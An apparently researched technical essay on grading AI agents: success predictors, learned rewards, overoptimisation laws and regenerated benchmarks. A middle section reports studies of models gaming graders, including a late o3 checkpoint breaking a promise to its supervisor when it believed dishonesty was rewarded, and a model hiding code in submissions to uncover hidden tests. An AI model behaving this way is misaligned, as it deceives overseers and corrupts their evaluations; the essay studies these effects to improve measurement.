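Suppose the 500 agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the predictor's errors in judging each agent's rate also have a standard deviation of 3 points. That is about the spread of WebJudge's errors on the six web agents in the previous section, though some of that spread was chance. The winner would then score 13.4 points above the average agent but actually be only 6.2 points better. If people had marked the same number of continuations without this bias, the winner would score 9.9 points above average and be 8.4 points better. Selecting on predicted success therefore still finds a good agent, but a worse one than human marks would find, and it overstates the winner's lead far more.

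### A learned reward in the Playhouse

Training applies more pressure than selection, because the agent can move towards behaviour that none of the original candidates showed. The DeepMind team tried training in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2022). People watched recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and wandering into another room earned a negative one. The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

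A reward model learned to give each moment t a value U(t), based on everything that had happened up to then. For two moments t₁ and t₂ with only positive marks between them, training raised the probability

σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Negative marks reversed the order. The agent's reward at each step was the change in U, so its total reward for an episode was the difference between the final and initial values. The agent also continued to imitate human players during this training, which probably kept it closer to behaviour that the reward model could judge.

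The predicted reward rose steadily during training, on both training and held-out episodes, but this alone would not show that the agent had improved, since the training was designed to raise that reward. Measures that the team did not train on give better evidence. In live interactions, people judged the agent successful 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human level. It also beat an agent trained only by imitation when annotators scored both on the suite, and it roughly doubled that agent's success rate on the scripted task of putting one object next to another.

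The agents trained on scripted rewards did well on the scripted tasks but struggled both on the suite and with people. So a reward can be accurate on its own tasks and still be a bad target if those tasks cover only a small part of what people ask for.

The researchers then ran two rounds of data collection and training on one kind of request, building a tower. In the first round, they collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, had people annotate them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. In the second, they collected and annotated 66,000 episodes with the new agent, added them to the old data, and repeated the training. The agent improved in both rounds and, after the second, scored higher than human players on a test suite made for this task.

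This is good evidence that a team can repeatedly improve an agent with a learned reward. But people annotated every round, and one kind of request took 121,000 episodes, so it doesn't show that the cycle works without fresh human labels. The team writes that a reward model like theirs "can only offer useful judgments in the neighbourhood of the current policy", meaning near the agent's current behaviour.

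### Judges as rewards for phone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* describes a more recent experiment in which general-purpose judges supplied the reward. The researchers trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter phone agent, UI-TARS-7B, on the easy tasks of AndroidWorld, a benchmark with a built-in program that checks results. One version got its reward from this checker, and the other three got theirs from the plain screenshot judge, running on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 or Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The checker then scored all four versions.

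The table gives each grader's accuracy against human labels on 205 existing AndroidWorld trajectories, then the success rates of the agents trained on that grader. The published precision and recall imply the false positive rates.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, best checkpoint | All 116 tasks, final checkpoint |
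|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in checker | 94.6% | 87.2% | 1% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 93.6% | 9% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 75.6% | 3% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 93.6% | 14% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate graders produced better agents, but the comparison favored the checker because the same program set both the training reward and the final score. The agent trained with the checker could score higher by learning its quirks as well as by getting better at the tasks. The researchers call that agent's result an upper bound.

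GPT-5.2 and Qwen are equally accurate overall but make opposite mistakes. Qwen has higher balanced accuracy (90% against 86%), yet the agent trained on GPT-5.2's judgments did slightly better at its best checkpoint. A false positive rewards the agent for failing, whereas a false negative only withholds a reward it deserved, so a strict judge may be better for training.

The evidence for this is weak, because the two agents both scored 25.9% at the final checkpoint. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps for 300 steps and reported the best, which is another case of selection. Each full-suite score is based on 348 attempts, so its standard error is about 2.4 points, and choosing the best of six equally good checkpoints could raise the reported score by up to 3 points. A team without a reliable checker could not have identified the best checkpoint. The reported computing time corresponds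 to one training run per reward, so the results do not show how much a second run would have differed.

No agent collapsed in this experiment. The agents with less accurate judges improved less, and the agent with the best judge was still at its peak when training ended. Longer training could produce different results. The judges' accuracy was measured on trajectories from four other agents, so it does not show whether the trained agents had begun to find the judges' weaknesses.

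### How far optimisation can go before it hurts

The classic measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao and colleagues in 2022 and concern written answers. They wanted to know how true quality changes as a model optimises a learned reward, but collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

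They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the distribution of answers had moved from where it started. If KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and original distributions, the distance is d = √KL. One method of optimising, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so choosing from 500 answers gives d ≈ 2.3. The gold score followed

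R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases, the gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears about 2.7 times further out. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

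Larger proxies and more labels delayed or reduced the fall in gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Random error alone could not explain the fall, because under the regressional model a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal effect.

Their formula also puts a value on fresh labels. If a team divides the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh human data in each, the final gold score rises by

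βd log k.

Two rounds, as in the tower experiment, would add 0.69βd, and four would add twice that. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed. Fresh labels do not remove regressional error, which is part of α and recurs in each round.

Later work has kept the general picture but changed the details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in d fits about as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of human comparisons, M. In their model, the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

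σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The first limit is the one that more optimisation can raise. Once K exceeds the second, only more labels help, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

The limit rises slowly as labels are added. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 37%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gain closely followed the square root of log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The theoretical model may also explain why old labels lose value when prompts change. If p fell from 1 to 0.001 with 300,000 comparisons, the limit would fall by about 30%.

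Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimisation to choosing among random draws from a normal distribution with only noisy information about which is largest. Choosing the best of 500 agents is nearly the same problem. They expect overoptimisation to be worse for long-running agents, but their experiments used written answers. The phone-agent results are consistent with less accurate rewards limiting the gain, but 300 steps of training did not produce the clear rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. A benchmark team cannot use either set of formulas to work out how long it can safely train an agent against a particular success predictor.

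### Models that side with the grader

Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that their curves might break down for models capable enough to show such effects. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a related tendency in a much stronger model. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

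As long as a grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers called the model more reward-seeking if the two copies' code more closely followed the grader preferences described in their documents.

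Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more often with the grader over users, company leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The checkpoints' choices between users, leadership and the law changed much less.

The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

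| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty was being graded, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. These are unreleased checkpoints of one model with artificially planted beliefs, so the percentages do not indicate how often a finished agent would cheat. The results suggest, however, that training can strengthen a general habit of working out what the grader rewards.

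Such a habit could carry over to a grader that the model has never trained against. In one case from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### Separate predictors for training and evaluation

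One possible solution is to train agents against one predictor and score them with another. This works well if the two make independent errors. Suppose an agent has learned to produce failures that the training predictor always accepts. An independent evaluator with a 15% false positive rate would still reject 85% of them. The Playhouse experiment separated training from evaluation even more strongly, since a model supplied the reward and people judged the result.

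Two models may share more errors than their overall error rates suggest. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, 18 failed phone trajectories fooled most judging methods running on GPT-5-mini, and 17 of those also fooled most methods running on Qwen. Only 71 of the 439 failures fooled most methods on Qwen, so if the errors were independent, the overlap would be about three.

An agent that learned to produce failures like these while training against GPT-5-mini would therefore keep nearly all of its false gains with Qwen as the evaluator. Training against Qwen and evaluating with GPT-5-mini is safer, because GPT-5-mini made the same mistake on only 17 of the 71 failures that Qwen marked as successes. The numbers are small, and the researchers think the shared cases may be ambiguous. Still, a team should check how often both evaluators mark the same failures as successes,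 and a lenient evaluator is a bad choice even if it comes from a different company.

The two predictors are likely to make the same errors when they see the same incomplete evidence. In one phone task, the agent had to create a note with a particular name and text. The screen showed both, so judges accepted the result, but the agent had never saved the file. A second model looking at the same screenshots would probably make the same mistake, while a program that checked for the file would not. In the Playhouse, a second camera angle could similarly show that an object only appears to be on a shelf.

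Predictors trained on the same human labels will also share the annotators' mistakes and conventions. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. Human evaluators would not reliably catch this if they watched the same view as the people who supplied the training labels. The gold-model experiments exclude this kind of error because they define the gold model's score as the truth.

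An evaluation predictor can also gradually lose its independence if a team uses it to choose which agents to keep. Keeping the agents that score best also selects for the predictor's errors, even if no agent was trained on its predictions. Keeping the predictor secret reduces this problem only if the team rarely looks at the scores, and capable agents may try to uncover how they are being evaluated. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

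A small human check on each trained agent would catch many of these problems. With the predictor that labels 85% of successes and 85% of failures correctly, about 89% of accepted continuations should be real successes for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. If people watched 100 randomly chosen accepted continuations and confirmed only 75, that would be strong evidence that the agent had found a weakness in the predictor or succeeded much less often than its score implied. This check takes far less work than collecting 1,600 marks, but the people doing it need evidence the predictor didn't see, or the agent may fool them in the same way.

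## Theory of benchmarks that are regenerated in cycles

When a team regenerates a benchmark, the predictor's verdicts determine the current agents' scores and influence which scenarios enter the next version and what the next predictor learns. A mistake in one version can therefore persist in later ones.

### The cycle as an algorithm

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* mentions the parts of the cycle in different places: model grading, scenarios taken from agents' failures, and new versions released in batches. Together they give this procedure:

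1. Run the current agents on the current version and let the predictor mark their continuations.
2. Harvest the cases that the predictor marks as failures.
3. Build new scenarios from those cases.
4. Have people mark some continuations of the new scenarios.
5. Retrain the predictor on the old and new marks.
6. Freeze the scenarios and the predictor, and release them as the next version.
7. Start again with newer agents.

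The DeepMind team's own example of harvesting used verdicts from human players. Full automation would replace these with the predictor's verdicts.

| Step | Error that can enter | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | Chance variation between continuations | More continuations |
| Grading | Consistent misjudgement of an agent or scenario | Human marks on that agent or scenario |
| Harvesting | Successes that the predictor marked as failures | A human check before release |
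| Building | Too many requests that current agents find hard | Reweighting, if the team recorded how it chose scenarios |
| Labelling | Slips by individual annotators | A second annotator |
| Labelling | A shift in what annotators accept | Regrading an anchor set, a fixed set of items with trusted labels |
| Retraining | Errors learned from bad labels | Correcting the labels and retraining |
| Release | Old and new scores on different scales | Running the same agents on both versions |

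More continuations remove only chance variation. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) notes the same limit for a system in which models both write and judge the test items.

Retraining can improve a judge even without new human labels. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a vision-language judge improved over four rounds, by about 10% in the first and 3% in each later one. The researchers could measure these gains because they tested the judge on the same two benchmarks every round. If they had also replaced the test items each round, they could not have told whether the judge had improved.

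Reweighting can undo the skew from harvesting. Suppose 80% of recorded interactions succeeded, and a team draws 80 scenarios from the successes and 80 from the failures. A new agent succeeds on 95% of the scenarios drawn from successes and 50% of those drawn from failures. Its raw score is 72.5%, but weighting the two groups by their shares of the recorded interactions gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. This works even if some interactions were sorted into the wrong group, because only each scenario's chance of selection matters. If the team harvests only failures, weighting cannot account for the requests it left out.

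### Harvested failures and the predictor's mistakes

If agents succeed in a share p of their continuations, the share of flagged failures that are really successes is

p(1 − TPR) / [p(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR)].

The table applies this to a predictor that correctly labels 85% of successes and 85% of failures. The last two columns show what remains if one or two people must confirm each failure, assuming that each person correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures and that all errors are independent.

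| Agents' success rate | Flagged failures that are successes | After one human check | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 41% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 61% | 15% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 77% | 27% | 4.0% |

Once agents succeed more often than the predictor is right, most of the failures it flags are actually successes. A suite built from these flagged failures consists largely of the predictor's mistakes unless people check them. Checking takes more work as agents improve. To find 160 real failures, people would have to check about 270 flagged ones when agents succeed 80% of the time, and about 700 when they succeed 95% of the time. Both numbers are still smaller than the 1,600 marks needed to grade one agent by hand.

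The effect on the next version depends on why the predictor was wrong. If it mislabeled one continuation by chance, the new scenario is a request that agents can already handle, and the suite is just easier than intended. If it misinterprets the instruction, it will keep labeling good continuations of that scenario as failures. Selecting only scenarios where the predictor labels all ten continuations as failures would filter out the chance errors but not the systematic ones.

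Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured a similar effect on ImageNet. People have rechecked the labels of its 50,000 validation images twice, and according to one check, 11.1% are wrong. Guo kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers tested got wrong according to the original labels. Of these, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled images of a single object that no classifier recognised, which is what such a filter should find.

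Guo writes the share of wrong labels among the surviving images as

θ = πc/f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the filter, and f is the share of all images that survive it. Here about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survived, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of survivors, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5.

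The errors in Guo's study are in the answer key rather than in a predictor's verdicts, but both kinds of filter treat any disagreement with the grader as a failure. Better models can make the problem worse. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) looked at 45 sentences from a sentiment dataset. A 70-billion-parameter model had given each sentence's label a probability below 0.7%, and three quarters of those labels were wrong.

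These results are relevant to automated schemes such as *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), which rewrites test questions, uses a language model to check the new ones, and keeps those that expose weaknesses shared by several models. Shared failure also concentrated wrong labels in Guo's experiment, so the reliability of the new questions depends heavily on the checking model.

Human checks seem to limit labeling errors. ImageNet-A is a benchmark of photographs that people selected for clarity from those a classifier got wrong. One annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a sample, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs without the manual selection, 24% of the remaining photographs had wrong labels, compared with 6.5% before filtering. The two sets of images differ, so the comparison is only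 suggestive.

Harvested failures may need more than one check each, because harvesting selects for labelling mistakes. At a 95% success rate, a second check cuts the share of harvested failures that are false from 27% to 4%. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarising its research in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports that one label per item is best for benchmarking when annotators are unreliable, which makes sense when a team can instead use the second label on another ordinary item.

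### Checking each version only against the last

The first version of the Standardised Test Suite had a rank correlation of 0.81 with interactive evaluation. Suppose the team checks each later version only against the one before it and finds a correlation of 0.81 each time. If the errors in successive comparisons are unrelated, the correlations multiply. The correlation with interactive evaluation then falls to 0.66 for the second version, 0.53 for the third and 0.43 for the fourth, even though each check still gives 0.81.

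The guaranteed correlation is lower still. For three measures A, B and C of the same agents,

ρ_AC ≥ ρ_AB ρ_BC − √((1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_BC²)).

With two links of 0.81, the lower limit on the correlation is 0.656 − 0.344 = 0.31. With three links it is −0.30, so the chain no longer guarantees even a positive correlation. The errors could cancel, which would leave the correlation above 0.66. But if each renewal exaggerates the previous version's errors, as harvesting can, the correlation will fall faster than if the errors were unrelated.

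Teams should therefore check each version directly against interactive evaluation, though this check is imprecise with few agents. The p-values in the DeepMind paper imply that its correlations came from about 19 agents. With that many, a measured correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value from about 0.56 to 0.92. A team would need more than 140 agents in each check to reliably detect a fall from 0.81 to 0.66, if it used different agents each time. Comparing individual agents' success rates on the two measures would reveal some changes sooner.

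Because the live standard can drift, a team can also keep the first version and its human marks as a fixed reference, and run new agents on it. The team should run more than one agent on both versions to link them. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired a set of command-line tasks in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran 19 agents on both versions, and found a rank correlation of 0.958.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses a benchmark of mathematical proofs that a computer checks, so grading errors are not a concern. After each generation, if the best agent solves more than 30% of the tasks, the system replaces some of them with harder ones. It then rescales the scores using only this agent, so that the agent gets the same score on both versions of the benchmark.

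Using the best agent to link scores between benchmark versions could introduce a bias. Its high score is probably partly luck, so it will tend to score lower on the new version even if that version is no harder. Rescaling to correct for this drop as if it were added difficulty would inflate later agents' scores. If each rescaling inflated scores by 5%, they would be 63% too high after ten rescalings.

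### When models also train on the new data

Some dynamic benchmarks also use the failures they collect to train models. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a platform where people write examples that current models get wrong. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt asked whether models keep improving under such a scheme.

The basic design, called the path model, alternates between training and data collection. It assumes a fixed population of cases, each with a correct answer of yes or no. Model builders train a model that has an error rate of at most ε on the current data. Annotators then find that model's errors across the whole population. The next dataset mixes the original data and all the batches of errors found so far in equal parts. After the last round, a vote among the models' answers determines the final prediction for each case.

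If models could fit their data perfectly, no two of them would share a mistake, and a vote of three would always be right. With imperfect models, suppose the original data are a fair sample of the population:

- The first model errs on at most ε of cases.
- Half of the second model's data are the first model's errors. To keep its total error at ε, it can repeat at most 2ε of those errors, and it errs on at most 2ε of the population.
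- For the third model, the same argument gives 3ε in both places.

The vote fails only where at least two models are wrong. Adding the three possible overlaps gives ε·2ε + ε·3ε + 2ε·3ε = 11ε². For ε = 1%, three rounds reduce the bound on the error from 1% to 0.11%. If the original data are not representative of the population, the bound gains a term that grows with their distance from it.

More rounds cannot guarantee an error of lower order than ε². Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any mixing and voting weights, there are problems on which the vote can stay wrong on at least ε²/8 of cases. In their construction, every model gets the same small group of cases wrong. Each model also makes many other mistakes of its own, so this group is only a fraction ε/2 of its errors. When annotators collect those errors, the group is a small part of each batch, and the next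 model can get it wrong again while still meeting its target.

Later models can also repeat earlier mistakes, because each batch of errors becomes a smaller part of the growing dataset. After about 2/ε rounds, or 40 for ε = 5%, a model can repeat all of an earlier model's mistakes and still be wrong on no more than ε of the dataset.

The theorem describes the worst case, so real benchmarks may keep improving after three rounds. Even the worst case leaves room for further gains, because ε²/8 is 88 times smaller than 11ε². The limit also isn't inherent in learning from mistakes. In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues analyse a method related to boosting, which keeps reweighting every case according to how the combined model handles it. Its error shrinks exponentially towards zero, but the reweighting requires a calculation over the whole population, which is rarely practical.

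### Mislabelled cases

The bounds so far assume that every case has a right answer and that annotators know it. Suppose instead that annotators label a share δ of cases at random. Any model will be wrong on half of those, however good it is. If the first model errs on at most ε of the population beyond that, random labels account for at least

1 / (1 + 2ε/δ)

of its errors. With δ = 10% and ε = 2%, this is 71%. Since the next dataset is half original data and half errors, the share of randomly labelled cases rises from 10% to at least 41% in one round. Shirali and colleagues prove that when δ is larger than ε, such cases keep a substantial share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Models trained on that data may then do worse on ordinary cases.

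One remedy may be to treat disagreements as possible label errors before adding them to the benchmark. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) do this in *DeepFact*, a benchmark for checking claims in AI-written research reports. A model that disagrees with a label must submit evidence, which an auditor compares with the reasons for the existing label. The team corrects the label if the new evidence is better, then scores the model.

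Specialists working alone correctly judged 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. After four rounds of reviewing objections raised by models, their accuracy was 90.9%. Four fifths of the hidden claims contained an error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. Separate error rates for correct and incorrect claims would show more clearly what improved. Still, the hidden claims let Huang and colleagues test whether revision was improving the labels, which agreement between models could not have shown.

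### A more elaborate design and two simulations

Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design. It runs the three-round process, combines the resulting models by a vote, collects the vote's errors, and starts another three-round process that includes those errors. After three such processes, a final vote combines the three earlier votes. The guaranteed error is of order ε³, and their proof gives 543ε³ when the original data are representative.

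| Error of a single model (ε) | Bound after three rounds (11ε²) | Bound after nine rounds (543ε³) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.75% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 0.44% | 0.43% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.05% |

The longer process has the better guarantee only when single models err on less than about 2% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that order ε³ is the best this design can guarantee. Deeper versions quickly become impractical because a design with k levels of three steps needs 3^k rounds of annotation.

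To see whether progress stalls outside the worst case, they simulated the path model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by how they relate. They kept only the examples that a starting model classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They repeated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, with different random starts. The vote's average error stayed above zero on both datasets, even after 20 or more rounds.

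The researchers also scored how closely each run resembled the construction in their proof. This score had a correlation of 0.46 between its fourth-round value and the error after 25 rounds on CIFAR-10, and 0.68 between its sixth-round value and the final error on SNLI. The error in those early rounds predicted the final error poorly on both datasets. The mechanism in the proof therefore seems to occur in practice, at least in small models. The image model had only 40,000 parameters and was 73% accurate on its training data. The experiments also did not have people collect new examples. Much larger models could stall later or at a much lower error.

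### What applies to a suite used only for evaluation

Shirali and colleagues judge a benchmark by the accuracy of the models that train on it. A test suite should keep its scenarios out of training, so the ε² and ε³ results don't predict how agents' scores will change or whether those scores remain valid. The results apply more closely to the success predictor, which trains on each round's labels. But for a predictor with a 15% error rate, the 11ε² bound is about 25%, so it guarantees no improvement. It guarantees one only when ε is below about 9%. The bound also assumes that people can find a fair sample of all the predictor's errors and that the definition of success stays fixed.

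Selecting continuations by failure concentrates doubtful cases even without training. Suppose annotators' marks are effectively random on 10% of continuations, and agents really fail on 5% of the rest. Half of the random marks are failures, which make up 5% of all continuations, and real failures among the rest make up another 4.5%. More than half of the selected continuations are therefore doubtful.

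As a test suite grows, its overall score can also become less sensitive to failures on old scenarios. If each version adds 160 scenarios and keeps the old ones, the original set makes up a tenth of the tenth version. An agent whose success rate on the original set fell from 80% to 40% would lose only 4 percentage points overall. The DeepMind team planned to keep reporting scores on earlier versions, which would reveal such a loss.

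### Reasons to regenerate

Despite these risks, a team can't keep one fixed suite forever. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala et al., 2022) estimates that early benchmarks such as ImageNet took several years to saturate, while later language benchmarks such as GLUE took about one year. By the time the DeepMind team described its suite in 2022, agents roughly matched average human players on it.

Test items also leak into training data, which is why some benchmarks add new questions every week or month, according to *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026). Repeated use can spoil a test even if its items stay secret. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), an attacker submits systems that choose at random between two language models for each prompt, then uses the leaderboard's feedback to combine these systems. The combined system's benchmark score overstates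 how well it would do on new questions. The paper leaves open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

Saturation alone may not justify replacing a benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) examined the questions that leading models got wrong in samples from 15 older benchmarks. For most benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from bad labels or questions, but some were real. Removing the bad items therefore made the old benchmarks useful again as tests of reliability. If a suite is meant to show whether an agent can be trusted with simple requests, it may be better to repair it than to replace it.

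A team may also want the benchmark to measure something new. If household agents can already fetch single objects, users may start asking them to tidy a room.

### Separating intended change from drift

To tell a planned change from drift, a team can set up a comparison before it builds the new version:

1. Write down what should change, such as the share of two-step requests, and what should stay the same.
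2. Run the same agents on both versions, including weak and strong ones.
3. Have people mark a random sample of continuations from both versions, and regrade an anchor set to check that their criteria haven't changed.
4. Divide each agent's change in score between the planned change, other differences in the scenarios, and the grader.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 85% of one-step requests and 65% of two-step requests. The old version of the benchmark contains equal numbers of each, and the team wants 80% of requests in the new version to be two-step. People graded the old version, and a predictor that is 85% accurate on both successes and failures grades the new one.

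| Measurement | Agent's score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, human marks | 75% | |
| Old success rates, new mix of requests | 69% | −6, planned |
| New version, human marks | 67% | −2, other differences in the scenarios |
| New version, predictor's marks | 62% | −5, grader |

Only 6 of the 13 points come from the planned change. The 2 points from other differences could easily be chance, since the standard error for 160 scenarios can reach 4 points. The grader's effect is easier to measure because people and the predictor mark the same continuations. With 600 continuations, the standard error of that effect is about 1.6 points.

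Another test is whether agents keep roughly the same scores and order in categories the team meant to leave unchanged, such as one-step requests, even if the overall ranking changes. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly requires a new version to pass regression checks on every component.

Running the same systems on both versions of a benchmark doesn't by itself show why scores changed. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared four ways of searching patient records on a clinician-checked version and on a newer one built without clinicians. Average recall, the share of relevant facts found, fell from 0.73 to 0.70. This small drop could reflect either different records or worse questions, because no humans checked the new items.

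If the goal has changed, interactive evaluation with the old mix of requests is no longer the right standard for the new version, so the team should repeat the evaluation with the new mix. It should also keep the old version in use for as long as it wants to compare agents across the change. For code review tools, *CodeReviewBench* (2026) similarly pairs a benchmark that takes in new data every day with a fixed one used to test any apparent change under controlled conditions.

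## What happened to benchmarks that were rebuilt

Several teams have rebuilt a benchmark and published scores from before and after. Few compared the new version with a standard outside the benchmark, so it is usually clearer how far the scores moved than why.

### The suite's later scenarios

DeepMind's team changed its scenarios about six months after introducing the Standardised Test Suite. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a new set of 162 scenarios and a separate set about building towers. People still graded the continuations.

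| | First version | 162-scenario set | Tower set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Two people playing together | A person playing with an agent | A person playing with an agent |
| What setters had to do | Follow a general prompt | Think of requests the agent would struggle with | Ask for a tower |
| Selection | By hand, ten per category, with easy and hard cases in each | At random from these episodes | From held-out episodes |

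In some recordings, a second person watched the agent and took over its robot when the agent was failing. The team used these takeovers to find more candidate scenarios.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* had warned that the suite could diverge from interactive evaluation if it included kinds of request that are rare in live play. Requests designed to defeat the agent are one example, since setters in the earlier live evaluations did not try to make it fail. Some of the new requests, such as arranging three objects in "ascending order", also leave annotators a lot to interpret.

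The team did not report a new rank correlation with interactive evaluation for either set. Its agent trained on human feedback beat the imitation agent on both measures, but comparing two agents gives little evidence about a whole ranking.

An experiment in the appendix shows the two measures coming apart. The team trained one agent on replayed instructions from human setters and another on instructions from a model that imitated them. Live users rated the two agents about equally. On the 162 scenarios, the agent trained with the imitation setter did significantly worse. On an easier set, the two were level again. (The team describes the easier set once as the suite's original scenarios and once as a newly collected set.)

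The harder scenarios may have revealed a real difference that live users' requests were too easy to expose. Or they may reward an ability that live users seldom need, and then the new set tracks the live standard less well than the old one did. The team would have needed live users who made equally hard requests to tell which explanation is right.

One instruction in the new set, to push the train engine with a water bird, is also one of the unseen tasks used to test the fine-tuned Flamingo detector. That test therefore probably drew at least partly on the new scenarios. If so, a success detector trained on the earlier annotations would have graded the first new version of the suite only slightly better than chance.

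### ImageNet, rebuilt from its own recipe

The best-studied rebuild comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated, as closely as they could, the process that produced the original ImageNet test images. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and about the same years. They then showed paid workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select the ones that matched a given category, such as goldfish.

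An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. At least ten workers saw each image. Recht and colleagues also measured the selection frequencies of some original images, then picked ten new images per category whose frequencies had a matching spread. This gave a test set of 10,000 images, now called ImageNetV2.

Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. The best model on the original set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a famous early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet the order of the models barely changed. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

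new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The slope is evidence against the explanation that years of tuning had fitted models to the old test images. Later models had more opportunity to overfit, so they should have lost more accuracy on the new images. Instead, each point gained on the old set came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new set. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could still have inflated every model's score on the old set by the same amount.

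They also built two other test sets from the same pool of photographs, and removed incorrectly labelled images from all three.

| How the team chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the original images' selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Took images that at least 70% of workers had selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Took the ten most-selected images in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

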